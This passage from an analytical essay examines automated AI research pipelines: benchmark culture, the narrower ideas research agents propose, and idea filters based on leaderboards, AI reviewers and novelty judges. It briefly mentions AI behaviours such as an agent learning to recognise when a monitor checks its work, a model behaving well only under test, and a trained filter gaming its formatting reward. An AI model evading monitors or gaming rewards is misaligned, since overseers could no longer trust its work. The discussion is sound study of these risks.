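A low score can also reflect the computers of the time. "The Hardware Lottery" (Hooker, 2020) introduced that term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that loses for lack of suitable hardware or software looks like a failed idea, which can delay progress for a long time.

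Neural networks are the best-known example. Researchers had worked out many of the central ideas by the 1980s, but training was very slow on ordinary processors, which mostly perform one operation after another. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers had developed for video games, perform many simple calculations in parallel, which happens to suit neural networks. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, won a competition on ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its nearest rival's. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it was much larger, with eight layers and 60 million adjustable parameters compared with LeNet's three hidden layers and 10,000 parameters.

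According to Koch and Peterson, deep learning could make more use of GPUs and larger datasets than other families of methods could. Klinger and colleagues describe how its success then brought investment, which paid for more data and better computing infrastructure and so strengthened its position further. A post on the processor design blog Computer Architecture Today argues that hardware still helps determine which ideas succeed. Current chips are extremely good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on, so an idea that needs something else has little chance of succeeding.

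The lottery makes the filter's signal in the earlier illustration depend on the available software and hardware as well as the idea. Testing more ideas doesn't help if they all run on the same chips. Automation might reduce the influence of software, since an agent can write specialised code for an unusual method much more cheaply than a person can. It would do less to reduce the influence of hardware, because new kinds of chips take years and a lot of money to develop.

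### The case for benchmarks

The contests of 1987 and 1988 gave people who disagreed about theory a result they could all check, which years of argument had not done. The share of words transcribed correctly was a crude measure that ignored meaning and grammar, but it was good enough to show that statistical methods worked better on real speech. The rule-based approach then lost support, which was justified on this evidence.

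Shared benchmarks also made progress cumulative, because researchers could see at once whether a change helped and build on it without repeating the comparison. Koch and colleagues add that benchmarks lower the cost of taking part, because a rich institution can pay for the data and poorer ones can compete on it.

Image classification models that rank highly on one dataset usually rank highly on others. If they didn't, it would be a serious objection to guiding research by benchmarks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracy scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but the ranking of models mostly does. Researchers built ImageNot from noisy web images to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main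 models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

The thousands of people working on one dataset were therefore learning more than its quirks. The concentration that Koch and colleagues measured may have harmed the search for good image classifiers less than one would expect. But a stable ranking of image classifiers doesn't show whether image classification deserved so much of the field's attention.

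In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in an award acceptance speech, because practitioners could make it work without understanding why. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied that sticking to methods backed by theory, and ignoring methods that work better, is like looking for lost keys under a street light. Critics of benchmarks usually make the same complaint about researchers who favor work that is easy to score. Both sides have a point, since theorems and leaderboards can each draw researchers to convenient problems. Koch and Peterson criticize the monoculture but allow that it seems to have brought the field closer to its old goal of general AI than free exploration did.

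Some safety researchers have urged their own field to adopt metrics. They argue that machine learning researchers make rapid progress once someone has made a vague aim measurable, and that a good metric can reveal small improvements, which then add up. They also argue that datasets last longer than methods. A safety researcher in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still works on today's systems, but might have built a dataset or a research community that lasted.

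The evidence for benchmarks is weaker for language models than for image classifiers. The Max Planck Institute essay gives two main reasons. First, models train on huge collections of web text, so one may do better than another only because its training data included more material like the test. Researchers can correct for this by training every model on the same task-specific data before testing. Second, general-purpose models are usually ranked across many tasks, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order at the top. This problem is harder to fix. Lotfi and colleagues also cite research showing that a handful of companies benefited from undisclosed private testing before their models appeared on a leaderboard.

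Lotfi and colleagues don't think the success of capability benchmarks justifies the same approach to safety research. Decades of use have shown that better scores on capability benchmarks generally accompany real progress. Nobody has shown the same for scores on alignment or interpretability, where people still disagree about what would count as success. The group supports developing such metrics but objects to using them to select research before anyone has checked that they track the goal. This seems right, although the same objection once applied to word accuracy, and DARPA could only find out how useful that measure was by trying it.

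### How neglected directions came back

Neural networks fell out of favour twice. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, an early and simple kind of network, could not solve certain easy problems. Interest collapsed and did not recover until the 1980s, when researchers showed that networks with extra layers overcame the limitation and popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to train them. By the early 2000s support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers turned away from neural networks again. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 AI course at Princeton that left its writer with the impression that neural networks were a backwater.

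The first revival of neural networks came from new ideas, and the second came mainly from GPUs and large datasets. A benchmark result in 2012 made the second revival hard to ignore. Researchers had neglected neural networks because of the same system of evaluation, and they returned within a few years once the networks could get the best scores.

Several other directions followed a similar path. Hidden Markov models date from the 1960s but needed faster computers, more data and DARPA's contest to succeed. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014, when computing power, data and training methods had improved enough for neural systems to compete. The LSTM, a network for handling sequences such as speech, also dates from 1997. It attracted few citations for about a decade but later powered widely used voice assistants.

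Generative adversarial networks learn to produce realistic images by training two networks against each other. The 2014 paper that introduced them did not claim to produce better samples than existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference. Human reviewers accepted it anyway, though a filter based on scores alone might well have rejected it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

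We know about these examples only because the ideas came back, so they are little evidence of how often good ideas disappear for good. Lotfi and colleagues accept this and compare research to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter. That is a decent reason to keep some variety in research, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on it.

Apart from generative adversarial networks, these directions recovered once they could achieve high scores. Work whose value doesn't show up in a score, such as a better explanation of why a network behaves as it does, can't recover this way. Safety and interpretability seem to have grown because people decided the work was important and funded it without waiting for it to do well on benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues point to prizes at major conferences, dedicated teams at leading AI companies and government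 safety institutes.

Neural networks also needed people who would keep working on them through years of poor results, as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others did while most of the field worked on other methods. An automated pipeline that gave each round of experiments to the methods that did best in the previous round would probably have dropped neural networks in the early 2000s, and it would have had good evidence for doing so. But a pipeline could also retest every abandoned method whenever a new chip or dataset came out, which few people would have the patience to do. That would help ideas that had lost the hardware lottery, provided that somebody set aside the computing power.

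## Which ideas research agents propose

A pipeline can also neglect a direction before any filter acts if its agents rarely propose ideas in it. In the earlier illustration, 300 of the 1,000 proposals were in the unscored direction. If agents proposed only 100 unscored ideas and 900 scored ones, the same filter would keep fewer than one unscored idea per batch on average, instead of about four.

Research agents seem to propose a narrower range of ideas than people do. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence about which research directions the missing ideas belong to.

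### How far the ideas spread

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 ideas from research agents in 155 research areas across 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. For each idea, an agent received five related papers (the seed papers) from one area and was told to propose something novel. The agents combined five language models with five frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work. In the simplest, called zero-shot, the model reads the seed papers and writes an idea in one pass. The other four let the model search for more papers, but only ones that existed when the seed papers came out. They also add rounds of self-criticism, planning in stages, discussion among several agents, or a tournament between competing hypotheses.

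Tang and Yang compared ideas using a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is 0 if their vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

*Breadth* is the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for the agents, about 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The agents had lower breadth in every one of the 12 fields except mathematics. The mathematical areas included Banach spaces and partial differential equations, so this exception is little evidence about the theory of machine learning.

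*Distance from the seed papers* is how far an idea lies from the average position of the five papers the agent started from. Agents' ideas averaged 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. The agents' ideas were closer in all 12 fields.

*Frontier coverage* measures how many of the most common tenth of keywords in a field's papers from the following year appear in a set of ideas. Agents' ideas contained 28.5% of these keywords, and the later human papers contained 36.5%. Agents score higher on this measure if they anticipate what will be popular. An agent that explored neglected directions would do badly on it but should do well on the first two measures, whereas these agents did badly on all three.

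| | Breadth | Distance from seed papers | Frontier coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |
| All agents | 0.554 | 0.322 | 28.5% |
| Zero-shot | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| AI Scientist (self-criticism) | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| ResearchAgent (planning in stages) | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| Agent Laboratory (discussion) | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
| Co-Scientist (tournament) | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |

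The zero-shot results suggest that narrowing begins before any filtering, because that framework keeps the one idea it writes and its ideas were still less spread out than human papers. Co-Scientist, which selects among competing hypotheses, had slightly higher breadth than the zero-shot framework. No framework did best on every measure. Agent Laboratory's ideas were furthest from the seed papers but had the lowest breadth, so its agents presumably moved away in similar directions. Using several models would help only slightly, because ideas from different models in the same area were on average just 0.570 apart.

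The design of the comparison probably explains part of the gap. An agent that receives five papers and draws on all of them will tend to propose ideas close to their average, while a human paper might cite one of the five in passing and be about something else. The human papers in the breadth comparison were the seed papers themselves, and ideas that blend several papers will usually be less spread out than the originals. Language models also write in similar styles, which the embeddings may partly reflect. It's hard to know how much of the gap would remain after correcting for these effects.

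Tang and Yang also had a language model check whether each idea contained a research question or a method that was missing from the seed papers. It found a new question in only 10.5% of the ideas and a new method in 90.4%. In computer science and other technical fields, the agents almost always kept an existing question. That would be bad for directions that people have barely started on, because those need someone to ask a new question first. But the main analysis has no comparable figure for human papers, many of which also apply a new method to a known problem.

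Tang and Yang's fourth comparison estimated an idea's impact from the citations of the 20 human papers nearest to it, and the agents again scored lower, at 0.387 against 0.492. This is the weakest of the four results because, when they tested the estimate on human papers, its correlation with the citations those papers received was only 0.155.

### Recombining the papers at hand

Two studies of idea types suggest that agents rely heavily on combining existing work. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models and asked for a new idea. They then had GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine models, label every idea by its motivation and kind of method.

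The need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

Human papers gave more weight than the models' proposals to explanation, measurement and risk, which resemble the concerns of interpretability and safety research. But they also gave more weight to optimisation, which is among the easiest kinds of research to score. If the models simply preferred work that can be scored, optimisation should have made up a larger share of their proposals than of human papers. The prompt may also have encouraged the pattern, since Chen and colleagues told the models to look for research gaps across the papers provided, and an obvious response is to propose connecting those papers.

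Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, found a similar habit in a different experiment. For each of 152 papers selected for talks at the 2026 ICLR conference, they gave an agent the paper's references and a broad direction such as "Agent Safety", then checked whether the agent's ideas resembled the paper's. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model they chose because its training data ended before the papers appeared. Current models may well do better.

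A checklist for each paper listed the elements of its idea, and an agent's idea scored 1, 0.5 or 0 on each element. The best idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average, and the average across all ideas was 0.15. The best ideas fully matched only 42% of the elements describing the research problem and 12% of those describing the method.

According to an automated check, 78.4% of the agent's ideas recombined elements of the references it was given. In a manual check of 20 cases, 17 of the agent's ideas were mainly recombinations, while none of the corresponding human ideas were.

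Scores depended heavily on the type of paper. Si and colleagues tested 20 papers of each type and got average scores of 0.49 for empirical analyses, 0.32 for new methods and 0.18 for benchmarks and evaluations. If agents are bad at inventing new ways to measure things, unscored work is likely to stay unscored for longer. But a low score doesn't show that the agent's benchmark ideas were bad, because many different benchmarks could follow from the same references. An agent that proposed a better benchmark than the original paper's could still score close to zero.

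The agent's experiment plans also relied on common models and standard metrics, and much less often included a metric designed for the research question. Si and colleagues excluded purely theoretical papers, so their study provides no evidence about theory.

### Proposals that no human paper shares

An idea that differs from human work might be an opportunity people have overlooked. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IdeaTaste*. They gave agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from six language models, and compared them with the papers researchers published from January to August 2026.

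The first comparison was between reference lists. The similarity of two lists is the number of works they share divided by the number of works that appear in either, so two lists of 20 works with 5 in common have a similarity of 5/35, or about 14%. The overall score combines each proposal's similarity to its nearest human paper with each human paper's similarity to its nearest proposal.

To compare ideas, the study used a language model to summarise each document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed on each part, and agreement counted for more on parts that rarely match.

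Human papers don't match one another closely on these measures either, so Zhong and colleagues used the match among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, where the raw scores were about 2% for agents and 12% for people. Each group of 300 proposals was compared with between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers, which explains some of the gap. But when Zhong and colleagues expanded some groups to the size of the human set, the scores levelled off well below the human level.

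Agents were much better at finding the same problems as people than at finding the same solutions. For example, one paper addresses language models that must repeatedly fetch parts of themselves from slow storage. It proposes training the model to reuse the parts already in memory. One agent proposed almost the same solution, while another proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which parts it would need.

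Eleven reviewers then rated 192 documents without knowing which were human papers and which were proposals. Half of the proposals had a human counterpart.

| Average rating out of 100 | Expected success | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals with a human counterpart | 54.2 | 66.2 | 39.2 |
| Proposals without one | 46.6 | 61.5 | 37.9 |
| Human papers with a matching proposal | 69.0 | 74.5 | 50.0 |
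| Human papers without one | 72.4 | 76.3 | 49.0 |

The proposals that matched no human paper did worst with reviewers, which counts against reading them as overlooked opportunities. A dislike of unusual ideas probably isn't the main explanation, because reviewers gave slightly higher ratings for expected success and feasibility to the human papers that no proposal matched.

The evidence is fairly weak. There were only 48 proposals of each kind, and their overall ratings were almost the same. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the human papers came from AI, so the blinding was only partly successful. There could also be a few excellent ideas among many poor ones, which an average wouldn't show.

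Resemblance to human work is also a poor guide to quality when comparing models. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model and got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet reviewers rated its proposals above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution.

### Counts by topic and type of contribution

These studies measure how widely ideas spread or how much they resemble human work. None of them sorts ideas into scored and unscored, so none shows that agents avoid unscored directions.

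Zhong and colleagues labelled each document as a method, an empirical analysis, an artifact (such as a dataset or tool), a position paper or a theory paper. Methods generally made up a larger share of agents' proposals than of people's, especially in machine learning systems and in world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. In every area, at least 99% of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's proposals were methods. Theory and position papers were rare.

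This is some of the best available evidence that agents neglect theory, but it isn't strong, because the four areas were machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research, where people don't write much theory either. The definition of machine learning systems explicitly excluded alignment, so that part of the comparison can't show whether agents neglect alignment.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong and colleagues tagged human papers and proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents, all about automated research, by task and method. When agents could choose their own topics, "AI scientist safety" made up 16% of their task tags. It wasn't among the three most common task tags for the 2026 human papers, so its share there was at most about 5%. Benchmark construction made up 27% of the agents' method tags and 7% of the human ones. So at least one model, in one area, proposed proportionally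 more safety work and more benchmarks than people did. Agents can propose many benchmarks without proposing the ones people chose to build, so this is consistent with the low reconstruction scores for benchmark papers.

However, those agents concentrated on a few topics and proposed nothing on most others. In an equal number of proposals and human papers, the agents used 36 different task tags, while people used 200. The ten most common tags accounted for 94% of the agents' task tags, compared with 44% for people.

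When Zhong and colleagues assigned each agent a topic, the number of task tags rose from 36 to 125. It rose to 192 when they also let agents read one another's proposals, although part of that increase came from proposals having more tags each. Showing agents which topics were common in the field, without assigning any, raised the number only to 39. Agents may therefore neglect many topics because nobody assigned them, which would be easy to fix. The person or program that writes the list of topics would then determine which directions the pipeline neglects.

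### What FARS chose to study

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the first public run of the company Analemma's pipeline of research agents, also called FARS. The run lasted 417 hours and produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each. The researchers gave the agents nine starting topics, such as continual learning, memory in AI agents, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether a model's answer is right. The agents were free to explore other topics.

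The agents added their own topics for 94 of the 166 papers, which together covered 67 topics. The largest topic they added was AI safety and alignment, with 13 papers, the same number as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Vision-language models had 7 papers and code generation had 6. None of the nine starting topics was specifically about safety, although the description of the one on training small language models mentioned making them safe.

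This is direct evidence that research agents can take up safety without being assigned it. It doesn't show whether safety got a larger or smaller share than human researchers would have given it, because nobody gave people the same nine topics and a comparable budget.

Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, studied the first 103 papers while FARS was still running. They mapped the papers by similarity of meaning and found that later papers increasingly fell in sparse parts of the map, although they had expected tighter clusters over time. Broad themes lasted a long time, while narrower topics tended to appear in short bursts. A steady share of the papers fell outside the main themes.

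That complicates the evidence of narrowing, but the two findings are compatible, because a pipeline can keep moving away from its own earlier papers and still cover less ground than people would. Pal and Mueller's map included no human papers for comparison. They also caution that its layout depends on the embedding model and the settings. The mapping method reduces many dimensions to two, so an empty area on the map doesn't necessarily represent unexplored research.

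Review scores were also consistently higher in some domains, and lower and more variable in others. Pal and Mueller used automated reviews, so these differences could come from the reviewer as well as the research. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missed related work or did too little statistical testing. Later papers were criticized less often for weak comparisons, but more often for testing their claims on too narrow a set of tasks or data.

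Human reviewers were harsher. In 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, volunteers gave an average rating of 3.17 out of 10, where 6 was the threshold for acceptance. They criticised the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, most often because the evaluation was too narrow or the results might not generalise. They criticised weak theoretical justification in 27.3% and praised novelty in only 31.9%. So FARS can produce many papers in a direction and still make little progress in it, and the count of 13 safety papers greatly overstates how much safety research it did.

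The rules for choosing ideas also limited the kinds of safety research FARS could do. According to Tang and colleagues, every idea had to lead to experiments that ran automatically, stayed within a fixed computing budget and needed no human annotation. An agent could propose testing whether a change in training makes a model refuse more harmful requests, with another model as the judge, but not a study in which experts read a model's explanations of its own behaviour and decide whether they are true.

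## Idea filters trained on benchmark results and reviews

Research agents can propose ideas much faster than anyone can test them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each of 35 ideas. Agents can take over most of that labour, but the experiments still use a lot of computing power. The 2,653 experiments run for *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took an average of about 65 hours each on a high-end graphics processor.

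A pipeline therefore needs an idea filter. Some filters predict how an idea would score on a benchmark, and others imitate a peer reviewer. (Developers have also trained filters on citations.)

### Learning from leaderboards

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small language model to predict which of two ideas would do better on a given benchmark. They built the training data from public leaderboards:

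1. They collected the 1,918 leaderboards for language tasks on Papers With Code that had at least two entries.
2. They found the paper that introduced each method. A language model then described the method, leaving out its name, date and results.
3. A language model also wrote a research goal for each leaderboard from the benchmark's description. One such goal is to detect cyber threats in network traffic with few false alarms. The team skipped 327 leaderboards because they couldn't find a usable description.
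4. They converted the results on each leaderboard to a common scale, and paired methods whose scores differed by about one, two or three standard deviations.
5. They labelled the higher scorer in each pair the winner.

This produced 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards, including 869 pairs kept for testing. Fine-tuning raised the small model's score on the test pairs from about 20% to 77.1%. GPT-5, a much larger model without this training, scored 61.1%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner with the two ideas shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

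The training and test ideas come from the same years, so this doesn't quite test whether the model can forecast new research. A harder test used 705 pairs from leaderboards for tasks outside language research, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 or later. Accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's, so much of what the model learned seems specific to language benchmarks.

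### Proposals without a leaderboard

The data record only which methods scored well on the 724 leaderboards, so an idea that never appeared on a leaderboard has no label. Each leaderboard began with a proposal for a benchmark, but the data include no rating of those proposals.

Suppose an agent proposes a threat model, which in safety research is an account of what an attacker or a misbehaving AI system could do and what needs protecting. The proposal might be that an AI agent could learn to recognise when a monitor is checking its work. The filter needs a research goal tied to a benchmark, and a rival idea with the same goal. Here there is no benchmark, so a pipeline could deal with the proposal in several ways, none of them good:

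- It could discard the proposal, in which case the pipeline neglects such work by rule.
- It could use the nearest benchmark, perhaps one for detecting harmful requests. But a threat model doesn't detect anything, so it should lose to any method that does.
- It could compare the proposal with another threat model. The filter would name a winner, because its training always required one, but nobody knows whether its choice would mean anything.

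A proposal for a new definition has the same problem. A better definition of deception by an AI system, for example, might lead to a benchmark a few years later, and then to methods that score well on it. The methods would have scores in the training data, but the definition would not. This is an extreme case of the selective labels problem, because unscored ideas have no chance of getting a label.

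How much this matters depends on how people use the filter. The filter compares ideas that share a goal, so it doesn't determine how much effort each goal should get. A company could use it to choose among methods for one benchmark and choose its threat models another way. The danger is that a developer will want a single filter for everything and require each proposal to name a benchmark.

### What prediction can save

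Wen and colleagues had already built a similar filter from GPT-4.1 and a program that searches for related papers. It predicts which of two ideas will win on more benchmarks in a given set. They trained it on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and tested it on 1,585 more pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. It was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without this training did about as well as chance.

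They also compared the filter with experts in language research on 45 pairs. The filter was right on 29 pairs, and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22. On another 33 pairs, each matching an unpublished idea with an existing method, the filter was right on 21. That result is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

Wen and colleagues excluded papers that weren't about empirical results, including those on "rethinking" or "understanding" a topic. That was reasonable for their purpose, since such papers often don't show one method beating another. But much interpretability research aims at understanding, so it would be missing from the training data of a filter built this way.

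These two studies measured accuracy rather than savings, which Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured directly in *AI Research Preference Models*. Their agent had 24 hours on one graphics processor to get the best score it could on a machine learning task, such as solving maths word problems. At each step it wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model chose one to run after reading earlier programs and their scores.

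The filter raised the average score across 20 tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. A version that also ran five-minute pilot experiments reached 0.729. Running all 15 candidates each time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, not counting the extra computing time. With either filter, the agent took about 15 hours to reach the score it reached in 24 hours without one. A run with a filter beat a run without one about 59% of the time, which is barely statistically significant because the margin of error extends almost to 50%.

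The pilot experiments helped a lot. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs, filters that only read the code and its history picked the better program 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 79% for a filter that could run five-minute pilots. A short training run gives a rough idea of what a long one will score, but there is no obvious, equally quick test for a new definition.

Wang and colleagues studied where a filter's accuracy comes from. They asked language models to predict the effect of changes to how AI systems are trained or run, then measured how well the predicted ranking matched the real one, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when the models had records of earlier experiments in the same setting. In one setting they tried 13 language models, and the weakest model with records (0.64) beat the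 strongest without them (0.62).

This supports the earlier suggestion that a filter trained on its pipeline's own experiments would get better mainly at judging scored ideas. In the earlier illustration, the unscored direction gets about 19 of the 100 places if the filter's correlation with true worth is 0.51 for scored ideas and 0.4 for unscored ones. If the correlation for scored ideas rises to 0.77, the unscored direction gets about 5 places. These figures are only a rough guide, since Wang and colleagues measured benchmark gains rather than true worth.

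Some experience also carries over between settings. Records from four settings raised the average correlation in a fifth from 0.63 to 0.73, even though none of the records came from the fifth. So experience with scored work might make a filter somewhat better at judging work that has few scores. But all five settings involved training small language models from scratch and had a score to predict.

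### Automated reviewers

A filter that imitates peer review can rate any paper or proposal, which makes it the obvious choice for work that has no leaderboard. However, its ratings may not be any good.

Yamada and colleagues tested The AI Scientist's automated reviewer on papers submitted to the ICLR conference, where acceptances and rejections are both public. They compared it with human reviewers using an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, in which two independent committees reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, and 66% on 2025 papers that were too recent to be in its training data. The second human committee also scored 66%.

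Similar accuracy hides very different mistakes:

| Reviewer | Rejected papers that people accepted | Accepted papers that people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Second human committee | 52% | 17% |
| Automated reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 17% | 45% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer told to reject when unsure | 41% | 18% |
| Automated reviewer told to accept when unsure | 0% | 88% |

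The last two rows come from separate tests of the prompt. Adding one instruction turned a lenient reviewer into a strict one without making it noticeably more accurate. Strictness probably affects unusual work more, because a reviewer is more likely to be unsure about it. A developer who adds "reject when unsure" to save computing power could therefore unintentionally exclude a lot of unusual work.

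Later studies have been less favourable to automated reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that, across 300 ICLR submissions, three language models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones but missed finer differences. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviews written entirely by language models gave strong papers barely higher scores than weak ones. The automated reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (2025) accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people, which is worrying for a pipeline that uses language models to both write and review papers.

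Presentation can also mislead AI reviewers. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its AI review scores, with no change to the science. They also found that AI reviewers agree with one another too much, so averaging five reviews from the same model, as The AI Scientist does, may remove less error than averaging five independent reviews would.

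*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers with fabricated results, depending on how the fabricator presented them. It also describes an experiment in which auditors looked for hidden flaws in a study's methods. They were right 53.7% of the time from the paper alone and 81.5% of the time with the code and other records of the work, while guessing would give about 50%. An automated research pipeline has all of these records, so this weakness looks fixable. But Ding and colleagues examined 22 systems based on language models, and none demonstrated an externally validated check inside its research loop.

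### Judging novelty

An idea is harder to review before anyone has tested it, because there are no results to check. Instead, pipelines often ask a language model whether the idea is novel.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, tested language models as judges of research questions. They reconstructed 1,434 questions that 746 computer science papers had set out to answer, then had language models propose their own questions from the same background literature. Model judges rated the generated questions as highly novel and preferred them to the human ones, especially when they saw both together. Human experts preferred the human questions and found many of the generated ones too narrow or too close to a single source paper. Each human question competed with the best of five generated ones, which favored the generated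 questions, but this wouldn't explain why the experts disagreed with the model judges.

Model judges also tend to avoid extreme scores. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) compared six models with experts on 1,381 ideas scored from 1 to 5 for novelty, and found that the models' scores clustered in the middle. A filter can't pick out the best few ideas if it gives most of them a 3, though clustering would be harmless if the scores still ranked the ideas correctly. Experts wrote all of the ideas in that test, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that the same was true of large-scale tests of novelty judges in general. A pipeline's judge, however, mostly has to rate ideas from other language models.

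Model judges did better in two small tests. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing 10 pairs of automated research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with one another. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) found 72% agreement between a model judge and human annotators on which of two proposals was more original, based on about 60 judgements. Because agreement among experts was low, judging as well as an expert isn't a very high standard here.

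### Baselines, ablations and conceptual work

Automated reviewers might also mark down conceptual work because it lacks the usual experiments. Machine learning reviewers generally expect a comparison with a baseline and an ablation, and Yamada and colleagues built both into The AI Scientist. A paper that proposes a definition has no such baseline. Its closest equivalent to an ablation might be showing what goes wrong without part of the definition, and a reviewer with a checklist could easily miss that.

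Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens. The studies of automated reviewers above don't report separate error rates for conceptual and empirical papers. Human reviewers of FARS papers complained about experiments far more often than about theory, but that isn't conclusive because every FARS paper was experimental.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether an automated reviewer is biased against conceptual papers by giving it conceptual and empirical papers that human reviewers had accepted and comparing its rejection rates for the two groups. They could then remove any mention of baselines and ablations from its instructions and repeat the test. If the gap shrank, the instructions would be part of the cause.

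There is some evidence that rubrics can count against diagnostic work. Sinhahajari and colleagues also scored research questions for "diagnostic framing", meaning that they mainly ask for an analysis or an explanation of a failure. The rubric treats this as a sign of narrowness, though the paper says that diagnostic questions aren't always bad. Of the 746 source papers, 731 were about methods, so it's unsurprising that diagnosis looked narrow by comparison. But a pipeline that used this rubric as a filter would mark down diagnostic questions that are important for safety, such as "Why does this model behave well only when it detects a test?"

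### The case for filtering by outcomes

There is a good case for training idea filters on results, because automated reviewers can easily overrate a well-written paper. An idea can sound novel and exciting and still fail, and the judgments of a filter trained on thousands of actual results should depend less on how good an idea sounds.

The evidence mostly supports this. When Wen and colleagues added the names of famous AI labs to the descriptions of losing ideas, their filter remained largely accurate. It also did well on pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had lost, which often misled human experts. Mule and colleagues reworded the winning ideas and found that accuracy changed little.

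Filters trained on results still have biases. Wen and colleagues used a language model to suggest possible biases, and 34 of the 289 they tested caused a notable drop in accuracy. For example, their filter was right 82% of the time when the winning idea put more emphasis on new conceptual frameworks for how models learn, and 61% of the time when it didn't. So the filter is biased towards conceptual-sounding ideas, at least among benchmarked methods.

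More seriously, neither team tested its filter against agents trying to satisfy it. Both suggest using such filters to train models that generate ideas, which would reward those models for exploiting the filter's mistakes. Mule and colleagues saw something similar while training the filter itself, when one version stopped giving reasons for its predictions but still received the reward for formatting its answer correctly.

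If the filter approves a method that doesn't work, the experiment will eventually produce a disappointing benchmark score, which the developer can add to the training data. The developer gets no such correction when the filter mistakenly approves a new definition.

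## Idea filters trained on citations, and what citations reward

Researchers can count the citations of any published paper, including papers that propose definitions or threat models and never appear on a leaderboard. A filter trained on citations can therefore learn about work that benchmark results don't cover. It can also correct its mistakes, though slowly, because researchers will eventually cite or ignore the definitions it approved.

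In the earlier illustration, a filter that was equally accurate for both directions would keep 70 scored ideas and 30 unscored ones, in proportion to the proposals. Citations could therefore help unscored work a lot if they track its value about as well as that of scored work.

### Teaching a model what gets cited

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a filter of this kind and then used it to train a model that proposes ideas. They define a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations, with no time limit.

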